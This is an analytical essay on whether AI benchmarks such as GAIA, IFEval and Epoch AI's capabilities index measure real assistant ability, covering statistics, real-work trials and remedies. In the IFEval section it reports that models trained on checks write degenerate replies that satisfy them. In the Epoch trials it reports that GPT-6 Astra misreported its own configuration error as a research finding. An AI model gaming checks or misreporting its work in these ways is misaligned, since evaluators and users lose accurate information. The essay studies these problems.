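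The main evidence for the third premise is that models' scores on different tests tend to rise together. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles about logic, dates, sarcasm and similar subjects. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's size could predict, so size does not fully explain the correlation.

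### Estimating the abilities behind the scores

Kearns wanted to turn construct validity into something that researchers can calculate. The starting point is a standard model from psychology,

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is the list of one model's test scores and *f* is a shorter list of hidden capabilities. *L* shows how strongly each test depends on each capability, and *e* is the error specific to each test, caused for example by confusing wording. If two mathematics tests are valid, both should depend strongly on the same capability, and a history quiz should depend on it less.

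When Kearns fitted this model to the raw scores, one capability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and it partly tracked model size. Earlier researchers had read a similar result as a sign of general ability in AI. Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for size, and made two changes:

- The capabilities depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, plus an error term.
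- Each score follows an S-shaped curve, which starts at the rate expected from guessing and levels off near 100%.

In the new "structured capabilities model", three main capabilities account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links the first to simple counting and parsing, the second to common sense and sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of many steps.

Kearns concludes that including model size shows the single general ability to be an illusion. The thesis's own comparison doesn't support this very well. With the S-shaped curve but without model size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, more than model size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant capability. Adding size improved two measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity, but slightly worsened the others.

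Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, Kearns fitted the model to the lowest 80% of scores and used it to predict the highest 20%. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant, even when the errors were compared task by task, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

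This approach is promising, but its results so far are modest and give the third premise only limited support. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice text puzzles, which Kearns describes as contrived, so their correlations don't show whether success at web research carries over to managing a calendar. Kearns did not use the IFEval scores that the data source also had for the same models. GAIA would be hard to include because its top entries combine several models, and companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models.

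### IFEval: 300 words and no commas

IFEval makes a narrower claim than GAIA, but its name still implies that it tests instruction following. A prompt in its style might be "Write an essay on the causes of the French Revolution, in at least 300 words, without using any commas." A reply that just repeats the word "revolution" 300 times would pass, because it has enough words and no commas, but a thoughtful essay would fail if it had one stray comma.

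Models trained on checks like IFEval's sometimes write such replies, as the repeated keywords in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments showed. Before anyone trained models on IFEval's checks, a defender of the test could reasonably say that models wouldn't write such replies unprompted, and that a test only has to work on the replies models really give.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case, in which pupils are coached for a test. The test is a valid measure of what the school cares about if coaching improves the pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but a poor one if it improves only their scores. By this standard, IFEval is a good measure of obeying simple constraints, since practice also helped with constraints the model had not seen. But it is a poor measure of helpfulness, because the same practice made answers to ordinary requests worse.

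Many ordinary instructions can't be reduced to a short program at all. The examples below are invented:

| Instruction | What a program could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this in 100 words for my boss" | The number of words | Whether the boss gets the points that matter |
| "Don't mention the price" | Whether "price" or a dollar sign appears | "It costs less than you'd think" |
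| "Use only facts from the attached report" | Whether quotations match the report | An invented fact in the model's own words |
| "Explain it to a ten-year-old" | The length of words and sentences | Whether a child would understand |
| "If the dates clash, ask me before booking" | Whether the reply contains a question | Whether the dates really clashed |

The last instruction is the hardest to test with a single reply, since it depends on what the assistant finds while it works and whether it holds back from acting. A person or another model can grade some of these instructions, but that brings back the cost and disagreement that IFEval was designed to avoid.

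### How common these weaknesses are

GAIA and IFEval are fairly typical. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark papers connect their tests to the abilities those tests are meant to measure. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones, and 29 experts read the rest. The final sample had 445 articles, each introducing a new or substantially changed benchmark.

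Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching, which GAIA uses, was at least part of the scoring for 81.3% of the benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. In its results, the review reports that 39.3% of the benchmarks relied at least in part on data that was easy to get, but its recommendations give a figure of 27.0%.

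These percentages depend on judgement. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the shortage of statistical testing is too large for reviewer disagreement to explain.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. GAIA does well on some of them and badly on others:

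| Recommendation | GAIA |
|---|---|
| Define the ability and measure its parts separately | Lists the abilities needed but doesn't define a general assistant; the leaderboard has no score for each ability |
| Measure only that ability | Strict answer formats also test formatting |
| Use a representative set of tasks | No defined population of requests |
| Explain the limits of reused data | Annotators wrote new questions |
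| Prepare for contamination | Withholds 300 answers |
| Use statistics to compare models | The leaderboard ranks systems by their best run |
| Analyse errors | The paper gives results by ability for Level 1 only |
| Justify the test's validity | Explains its design and limits, without comparing its questions with real requests |

The reviewers apply the same list to GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more doubtful of it as a test of logical reasoning. Similarly, GAIA is a good test of whether a system can find and combine facts to answer a precise question in English, but a more doubtful test of whether the system is a general assistant.

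### The case against "general" benchmarks

Some critics think no benchmark can deserve the word "general". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms cover arbitrary categories, such as carrots and things found on a wall, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

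Their first objection is that such benchmarks contain a similar mixture of tasks. GLUE, a set of tests of "general language understanding", began with about 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Its makers narrowed these down partly on practical grounds, such as licences and file formats, and did not use a theory of language to decide which tasks belonged.

Their second objection is that a general label hides where the data came from. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was supposed to cover all kinds of objects from around the world, but in one analysis, 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

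They also object to how people use the results. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI". Two years later, GAIA's creators also used the word "milestone".

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing methods on a well-defined task, but they argue that adding more tasks to a benchmark won't make it a measure of general ability. For broader questions about a system, they recommend other methods, such as audits, test suites that cover a problem systematically, and close study of errors.

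Much of this critique applies to GAIA. Its questions cover whatever the researchers and annotators thought of, and its English-only sources have the same kind of slant as ImageNet's photographs. But GAIA's paper is more open about its limits than the critique would suggest, and its section on language and culture concedes the main point.

### Why a broad test may still be worth having

The museum comparison proves less than it seems to. No finite set of questions can contain every request, but a sample doesn't have to. An opinion poll of a thousand well-chosen people can describe a country of 50 million. A carefully drawn sample of requests might likewise support a general claim, though Raji and colleagues show that a haphazard collection can't.

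In 2021, most systems did one job, so a separate test for each job made sense. People now use the same assistant for spreadsheets, travel and medical questions, and someone choosing an assistant can't run a specialised test for every use, so they need a broad one. A broad test is also harder to train for, because practice on one type of task raises only a small part of the score.

Freiesleben describes how to base such a test on a theory. Researchers first write down which tasks make up the ability and how it should relate to other abilities. They then design a test for each task, combine the results into a weighted score, and check whether the scores of many models show the expected relationships. If they don't, either the tests or the theory must change, and Freiesleben would suspect the tests first because benchmark design is still immature.

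To assess reasoning, Freiesleben would start with the theory of human abilities, since people will understand the word in its human sense anyway. Kearns thinks this approach misrepresents models because they differ too much from people, and prefers to infer capabilities from the scores. The two approaches could converge, since Freiesleben expects the human theory to need changes for AI, and Kearns's next step would be to test capabilities specified in advance.

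Neither approach yet covers assistants. Human psychology has no established theory of what makes a good general assistant, and the available scores come mostly from puzzles and exams. Sampling real requests would be a more direct start, because it would at least define a population of tasks, which GAIA lacks. Most of those requests would have no short answer to match, so a fairer sample could not use the easy, exact grading that made GAIA popular.

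## Predictive validity: do the scores forecast performance at real work?

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance on other tasks that matter. Researchers can check it without agreeing on what a "general assistant" is, as the employer can with Cronbach and Meehl's block-stacking test.

The equivalent study for AI would give many systems both GAIA and a set of real jobs, have people judge the work without knowing the GAIA scores, and compare the two sets of results. It would need systems whose scores differ by more than chance error. Suppose the leading systems' true GAIA scores have a standard deviation of one point, and each measured score has an independent chance error of 1.4 points, about the standard error of the June 2026 record. Only about 34% of the variance in measured scores would then reflect true differences. Even if true ability completely determined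 job performance, the correlation between measured score and job performance would be at most √0.34, or 0.58. A saturated test is therefore a poor guide to differences among the leading systems, even if its questions are good.

### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

*Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so a model that ranks high on one usually ranks high on another. The median is 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a model's coding score predicts its mathematics scores almost as well as its other coding scores.

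Some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, which makes their correlations unreliable. Two unrelated tests would produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more on five models about 12% of the time. Correlations can also be high because the models span many years. METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Someone choosing an assistant compares only current models, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may disagree more on those.

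### One general factor, and what is left over

When many scores rise together, a single number can summarise most of them. The usual method is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then looks for a second weighted sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, and all the scores are on a common scale, the first component's share of the variation is

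(1 + (*k* − 1) *r*) / *k*.

With 39 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 20/39, or 51%.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation in scores. Its largest weights were all positive and similar (0.19 to 0.30) across tests as different as graduate-level science, programming and video games, as one would expect from a general factor. The analysis covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Most models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models, which probably makes the scores look somewhat more alike than they are.

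The second component was much smaller, and only borderline significant in a comparison with random data. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world a high general score would be a poor guide to performance in any job that developers have not trained for.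 Epoch takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's own summary measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. This approach comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

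According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*ᵦ (*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ))).

*C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*ᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*ᵦ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together using only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values.

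The formula also describes how a test saturates. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the capability of Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and that of GPT-6 Astra at 169. The formula would give them 91% and 87% on WeirdML, but 99.8% and 99.3% on ARC-AGI, which would barely distinguish the two models. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

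Like any average, the index hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four skills and adds human results, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

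*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a different objection by comparing the ECI to IQ. The size of each step on the IQ scale depends on the statistical model, so a rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. This matters more for extrapolating a trend than for choosing between two models, which requires only their order.

### Would GAIA or IFEval add anything?

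A GAIA score could correlate well with job performance and still be useless to someone who already knows a model's ECI. Let *a* be the correlation between the index and job performance, *b* the correlation between GAIA and job performance, and *c* the correlation between GAIA and the index. The share of the variation in job performance that the two scores explain together is

*R*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²).

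Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.7. The index alone then explains 64% of the variation. Adding GAIA raises this to only 64.1% if GAIA and the index correlate at 0.85, but to 76% if they correlate at 0.5. (All these correlations are invented.) A test adds the most when it predicts the work and correlates weakly with the scores people already have.

GAIA has a reasonable chance of helping to predict performance at real work for systems below the top. Its tasks require browsing and long chains of actions, so they are closer to the office and computer-use tests in Epoch AI's second component than to an exam. A GAIA score also reflects both the model and its scaffold, which buyers use together. But neither GAIA nor IFEval appears in Epoch's lists of the most heavily weighted tests, so those lists don't supply the missing correlations.

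IFEval can do little to predict which leading models will perform better at real work, because their scores are nearly identical. IFBench ranks models differently from general capability, but this is useful only if the ranking predicts performance at real work. If the strong Claude models with low IFBench scores lost points for refusing to make an answer worse to satisfy a constraint, a high score could even be a bad sign for ordinary work.

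Some evidence suggests that a combined scale forecasts better than a single test. Notes by the blogger chrisg777, which share the title of the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe an attempt to predict METR's results. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62% of the variation, less than the combined scale did. A few did better than the combined scale, but none of them had more than 13 models in common with METR, so their advantage could be due to chance. METR's results also come from a test, and the comparison with work that an employer would accept is more important.

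### Epoch's own work as a test

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index.

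The models were weak mostly in judgement. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

An earlier round in October had tested the preceding versions of the two leading models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas:

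- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Graders had a list of requirements for each task, and a model's score was the share it met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a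 cluttered chart.

A model that meets 82% of requirements on average may still complete few tasks in full. If each task had 20 requirements and the model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 in about 2% of tasks. To meet all 20 in half of the tasks, it would need an almost 97% chance of meeting each one.

In these two rounds, the index was a poor guide for choosing between the leading models. In November the top two scored about the same on the index, but their work differed by 17 points. In October their work was equally good, but their index scores differed. Bogaart and colleagues published a calculation a few weeks later that gave a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1. The index was a better guide across a wider range of models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leaders by six to seven months on Epoch's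 cybersecurity index, and they struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

### How far one employer's tasks can go

Eleven tasks is a very small sample. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be just large enough to rule out chance, but with more variation between tasks or a lower correlation, it would be inconclusive. This calculation uses the number of tasks in the October round and a guess about the variation, but it gives a fair idea of how strong the evidence is.

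The choice of tasks also affects how bad the models look. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once a model can do them, no model will ever meet the standard on the tasks that remain. The results accurately describe what Epoch still needs people for, but they understate how much of its work AI can do.

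Epoch is also an AI research organization, and its standards for a chart or a research plan may differ from those of an insurer or a hospital. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with one that a paid professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did as well as the professional or better on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the benchmark's launch did so on 2.5%. These percentages count whole projects, so they aren't comparable with Epoch's share of requirements met, but in both studies leading models fell well short of a professional standard on most of the work.

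The top two models swap places on a third test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, whereas Epoch ranked Fable higher. Kan and colleagues put Astra first even though they call it "bad at software engineering". They chose fields in which they expect AI to be most valuable, while Epoch chose work its own staff do. Neither choice is wrong, because real work covers many different jobs. A score that forecasts performance at one job may not forecast it at another, so an employer's best evidence is a trial on its own tasks.

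### What accuracy leaves out

People who use an assistant at work also need to know when they can rely on it. Princeton's reliability project tested 15 agents on GAIA, and its *Benchmark* page gives several scores besides accuracy. The table shows five of the agents. All the scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Accuracy | Consistency of results | Calibration | Confidence separates right from wrong | Robustness to rewording |
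|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

An agent would have a consistency of 0.84 if repeated attempts always gave the same result on 84% of the questions and were equally likely to succeed or fail on the rest. The most and least accurate agents are equally consistent, because an agent that always fails is consistent too. The agent with 62.8% accuracy is much less consistent. Across all 15 agents, accuracy and this kind of consistency have a rank correlation of only about 0.3, which is too weak to rule out chance in such a small sample.

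Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. It usually improves with accuracy, but some of that improvement is automatic. An agent that states 90% confidence in every answer is off by 77 points if it gets 13% of the answers right, and by only 11 points if it gets 79% right, even though it is no better at identifying which answers are likely to be wrong.

The fourth column avoids this problem. It gives the probability that an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent has the lowest score of the 15, at 0.57, so its confidence hardly helps a user find its mistakes. For work that someone has to check, the agent with 68.5% accuracy and a score of 0.80 could be the better choice.

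The agent that ranks first for overall reliability ranks tenth for coping with reworded questions. The only agent with a perfect score for coping with rewording answered just 34.4% of the questions correctly. Accuracy is still somewhat useful as a guide to overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.7.

### Instructions that have to last for a whole task

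By 2025, leading models such as GPT-5 scored above 90% on IFEval, which should predict how well an agent follows instructions at work. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which ran GPT-5 and eight other models as agents, reports from their logs that on two of the benchmarks, agents broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of the tasks they failed.

The two results are compatible. IFEval checks one reply, while an agent has to follow its instructions through dozens of steps. If an agent has a 98% chance of obeying at each step, and the steps are independent, it will break an instruction at least once in 64% of 50-step tasks. Agents also have to notice when an instruction applies. On a customer-service test, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, a mistake that checks on word counts or commas would not predict.

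Breaking instructions may not have caused all of the 60% of failures in which it occurred. An agent that is already failing may break an instruction as a last resort. The figure also covers only failed tasks, and if agents broke instructions almost as often when they succeeded, the violations would explain little. Following instructions can even lower a score. AssistantBench tells models not to guess, and some, such as Claude Opus 4.1, followed that instruction so cautiously that they withheld correct answers they had found. Still, the logs show that a model can score above 90% on IFEval and be unreliable at following instructions during a long task.

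### Can rankings hold when the scores do not?

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the study of training on the test task, is more optimistic about benchmarks than this evidence might suggest. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", broken but fixable. He explains their success partly by the fact that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. If three models score 80%, 75% and 70% on an old test and each does 12 points worse on new data, the original scores were too high, but the first model is still the best choice.

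The classic example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, so years of competition on the original images had not simply rewarded models adapted to them.

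ImageNet's competitors mostly trained on the same images, so no model had a head start from better-matched data. Developers of language models choose their own training data, which can change the rankings on tests such as GAIA and IFEval. Giving all the models the same practice almost erased the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8k, and ERNIE fell from first place to last once its memorised answers no longer counted. On LiveBrowseComp, by contrast, all the scores dropped but the order changed fairly little. Rankings seem to hold up unless memory or practice helps some models much more than others.

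ImageNet's other advantage was the size of its usual test set, which had 50,000 images, so the standard error of a 75% score is about 0.2 points. On a 300-question test with scores around 90%, the standard error of the gap between two systems is about 2.4 points if their errors are independent. A system that is truly one point better will come out ahead only 66% of the time, and two such tests will agree on the order 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the systems are ten points apart, at 80% and 90%, the two tests will agree more than 99% of the time.

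Hardt's argument is therefore a good reason to trust GAIA when it separates a system scoring 50% from one scoring 80%, provided that neither had access to the answers. It doesn't help with ranking the top fifteen systems, where a probability shows the uncertainty better than a rank does. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place on Epoch's index with 169 points each, and Bogaart and colleagues now give Astra a 72% probability of being the more capable of the two, as measured by benchmark scores.

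## Which remedies work against which cause

Reporting probabilities instead of ranks is an honest way to present a tie, but it doesn't break one. Benchmark designers have tried several ways to make scores informative again, and each helps with some problems but not others:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding answers | Copied answers | Ties, narrow tuning | Outsiders can't check the key |
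| Replacing questions | Memorised questions, outdated keys | Narrow tuning | Old and new scores are harder to compare |
| Writing harder questions | Scores near the ceiling | Contamination | Writing and grading take longer |
| Adding questions | Chance error | Inflated scores, faulty keys | Annotators and computing |
| Scoring more finely | Ties caused by pass/fail grading | Tasks with one right answer | Each task needs a quantity to measure |
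| Changing the environment | Abilities the old test missed | Depends on the new design | A simulation may differ from real use |
| Retiring the test | Decisions based on a worn-out score | The need for a replacement | The record of progress breaks off |

### Withholding answers

Withholding the answers to GAIA's 300 test questions protects against contamination but doesn't prevent models from tying. The study of 60 benchmarks found no sign that the few private tests it included saturated more slowly.

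Scores on GAIA's public questions need much more checking. Dastidar re-graded every stored GAIA run of a company's agent and corrected the company's earlier validation score from 77.6% to 75.2%, because part of the old figure counted the best of three attempts. An audit of what the agent had retrieved flagged seven of the 165 runs behind the new score, all seven of which had been marked correct. Counting those seven as wrong would lower the score to about 71%. Dastidar does not claim that the agent beats other systems and calls the withheld set "the decisive surface" for such comparisons.

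A stricter arrangement is for an outside tester to keep the questions and run the models itself. Artificial Analysis does this for some of the tests in its overall index. On 4 September 2026, it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% to make the results harder for labs to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Testing a closed model still sends the questions to its developer's servers, so the arrangement relies on developers not keeping them for training. It would be hard to adopt for GAIA because developers run their own scaffolds and upload only the answers.

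### Replacing questions and making them harder

The GAIA paper suggests replacing broken questions every year and estimates that each question takes two hours of annotator time. Replacing 100 of the 300 withheld questions would therefore take about 200 hours, which would probably cost less than the $30,000 one company spent on the scaffold behind the June record. LiveBrowseComp's questions would need replacing much more often because they are about facts less than 90 days old.

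New questions remove the benefit of memorised answers, but not the benefit of narrow tuning. Their effect on scores can also be hard to interpret. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by removing questions that were public or that models had saturated, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones. Models' scores on the test's index fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. Removing easy questions should lower scores and correcting wrong answer keys should raise them, so the small net change doesn't show how much the public questions had inflated the old results.

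Harder questions deal with the ceiling more directly. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual approach as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that a human expert can solve within a few hours but current AI cannot. It argues that this approach no longer works and that a new test must give up at least one of those features. For example, Epoch laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to finish in well under half an hour. Epoch also suggests longer tasks, work that people must judge, and problems that no human has solved. All of these take more time and money than the usual approach.

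GAIA's hardest questions needed repair most often, so making an even harder version would probably take more work per question.

Designers can also make a test harder by deleting its easy questions, but this leaves fewer to compare systems with. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis removes the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts and scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra leads with 72%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 61%. With 40 questions, the standard error of each score can reach seven or eight points, so even an 11-point lead could be due to chance.

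### How many questions would separate the leaders?

Suppose two systems score around 90% and differ by 2 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap on *n* questions is

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / *n*) = 0.424 / √*n*.

For the gap to count as significant at the usual 95% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors:

0.02 ≥ 1.96 × 0.424 / √*n*, so *n* ≥ 1,729.

A test therefore needs roughly 1,700 questions, almost six times as many as GAIA's withheld set. It needs fewer if the tester compares the two systems' results question by question, because a correlation of *r* between those results multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*. With a correlation of 0.5, about 860 questions are enough.

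These are minimum figures. If the true gap is 2 points, chance will make the measured gap smaller than 2 points about half the time, and the test will then miss the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many questions:

| Correlation between the systems | For a measured 2-point gap to be significant | For an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 3,500 |
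| 0.5 | 860 | 1,800 |
| 0.8 | 350 | 710 |

Writing another 1,400 questions at two hours each would take 2,800 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. A single GAIA run on a leading model already costs up to $2,829 before savings from caching, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. If that run covered the 165 public questions, running 1,700 would cost up to about $29,000 at the same rate.

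Repeating the same questions shows how often a system succeeds on each one, but not how it would do on others, so it cannot fully replace a larger test. A larger test would give more precise scores, but it would not remove the effects of any contamination or narrow tuning. It makes little sense to spend thousands of hours distinguishing two systems that are 2 points apart if errors in the answer key could account for 3 to 10 points.

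### Scoring more than pass or fail

Hu and co-authors Zihan Dong and Qishi Zhan argue that many agent benchmarks stop ranking systems while their tasks still contain useful information. They re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and describe two faults in pass/fail grading.

A few hundred pass-or-fail results carry too little information to separate similar agents. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, each solve between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and none of the 45 pairs differs by more than chance could explain. Together the ten solve 91%, so they haven't hit a ceiling. The tests that check the repairs are also unreliable, as stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs. Correcting these errors reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, about as many as deleting the same share of passes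 at random. The order of neighbouring agents on this leaderboard is therefore mostly due to chance.

Pass/fail scoring also gives no credit for doing better than the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants compete for the best score. Its official scoring separates the top ten models into three groups. When Hu's team rescored the same runs by recording only whether each model had matched the median human, all ten tied, although 47.8% of all runs had beaten that human.

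Raising the pass mark only moves the problem. Requiring a model to match the contest winner split the top ten of the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest. The researchers propose a graded score instead:

*s* = *G* × min(3, max(0, log(*J*/*B*) / log(*R*/*B*))).

*G* is 1 if the work passes a basic check and 0 if it doesn't. *J* is the measured result, such as a program's speed, *B* is a baseline and *R* is a strong reference solution. Suppose a slow database query takes 8 seconds and an expert's version takes 4. An agent that matches the expert scores 1, one that reaches 2 seconds scores 2, and one that reaches 1 second scores 3. Half a second would score 4, but the formula caps scores at 3. A version that returns the wrong data scores 0, however fast it is. Pass/fail grading with a 4-second limit would give all the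 correct versions the same score.

The logarithm gives equal credit each time an agent doubles the speed, whatever the units. The limit of 3 keeps a few tasks from determining the whole result. Without it, one task on SWE-fficiency, a code-speed benchmark, would account for a third of the score because the expert had improved that task's code by only 0.1%.

On ALE-Bench, the graded score restored the three groups. But on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the top ten into four groups, and the graded score reduced this to three. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, but failed tasks dominate it, and it couldn't separate any of the seven models tested.

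The team also re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, with four models and three attempts each. Three of the models tied on pass/fail scoring. On one task that all three passed every time, Claude Opus 5 made the program 10.9 times as fast in its median run, compared with 1.3 times for the others. Graded scoring shows clear differences on single tasks like this, but the evidence that it improves the overall ranking is weak. It separated only one of the tied pairs, and not when the researchers looked at passing runs alone.

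### Would a graded score work for GAIA?

Open-ended scoring would mostly not help with GAIA, because a right answer leaves no room to do better. If a clinical trial enrolled 90 people, no answer can beat 90, and 89 isn't nearly as good, since the system may have read the wrong page. Hu's team did not examine GAIA, but found no measurable quantity in samples of 80 tasks from three other agent benchmarks. For tasks with one correct result, they recommend a stronger check and a separate record of cost, unless the task is rewritten to measure a quantity.

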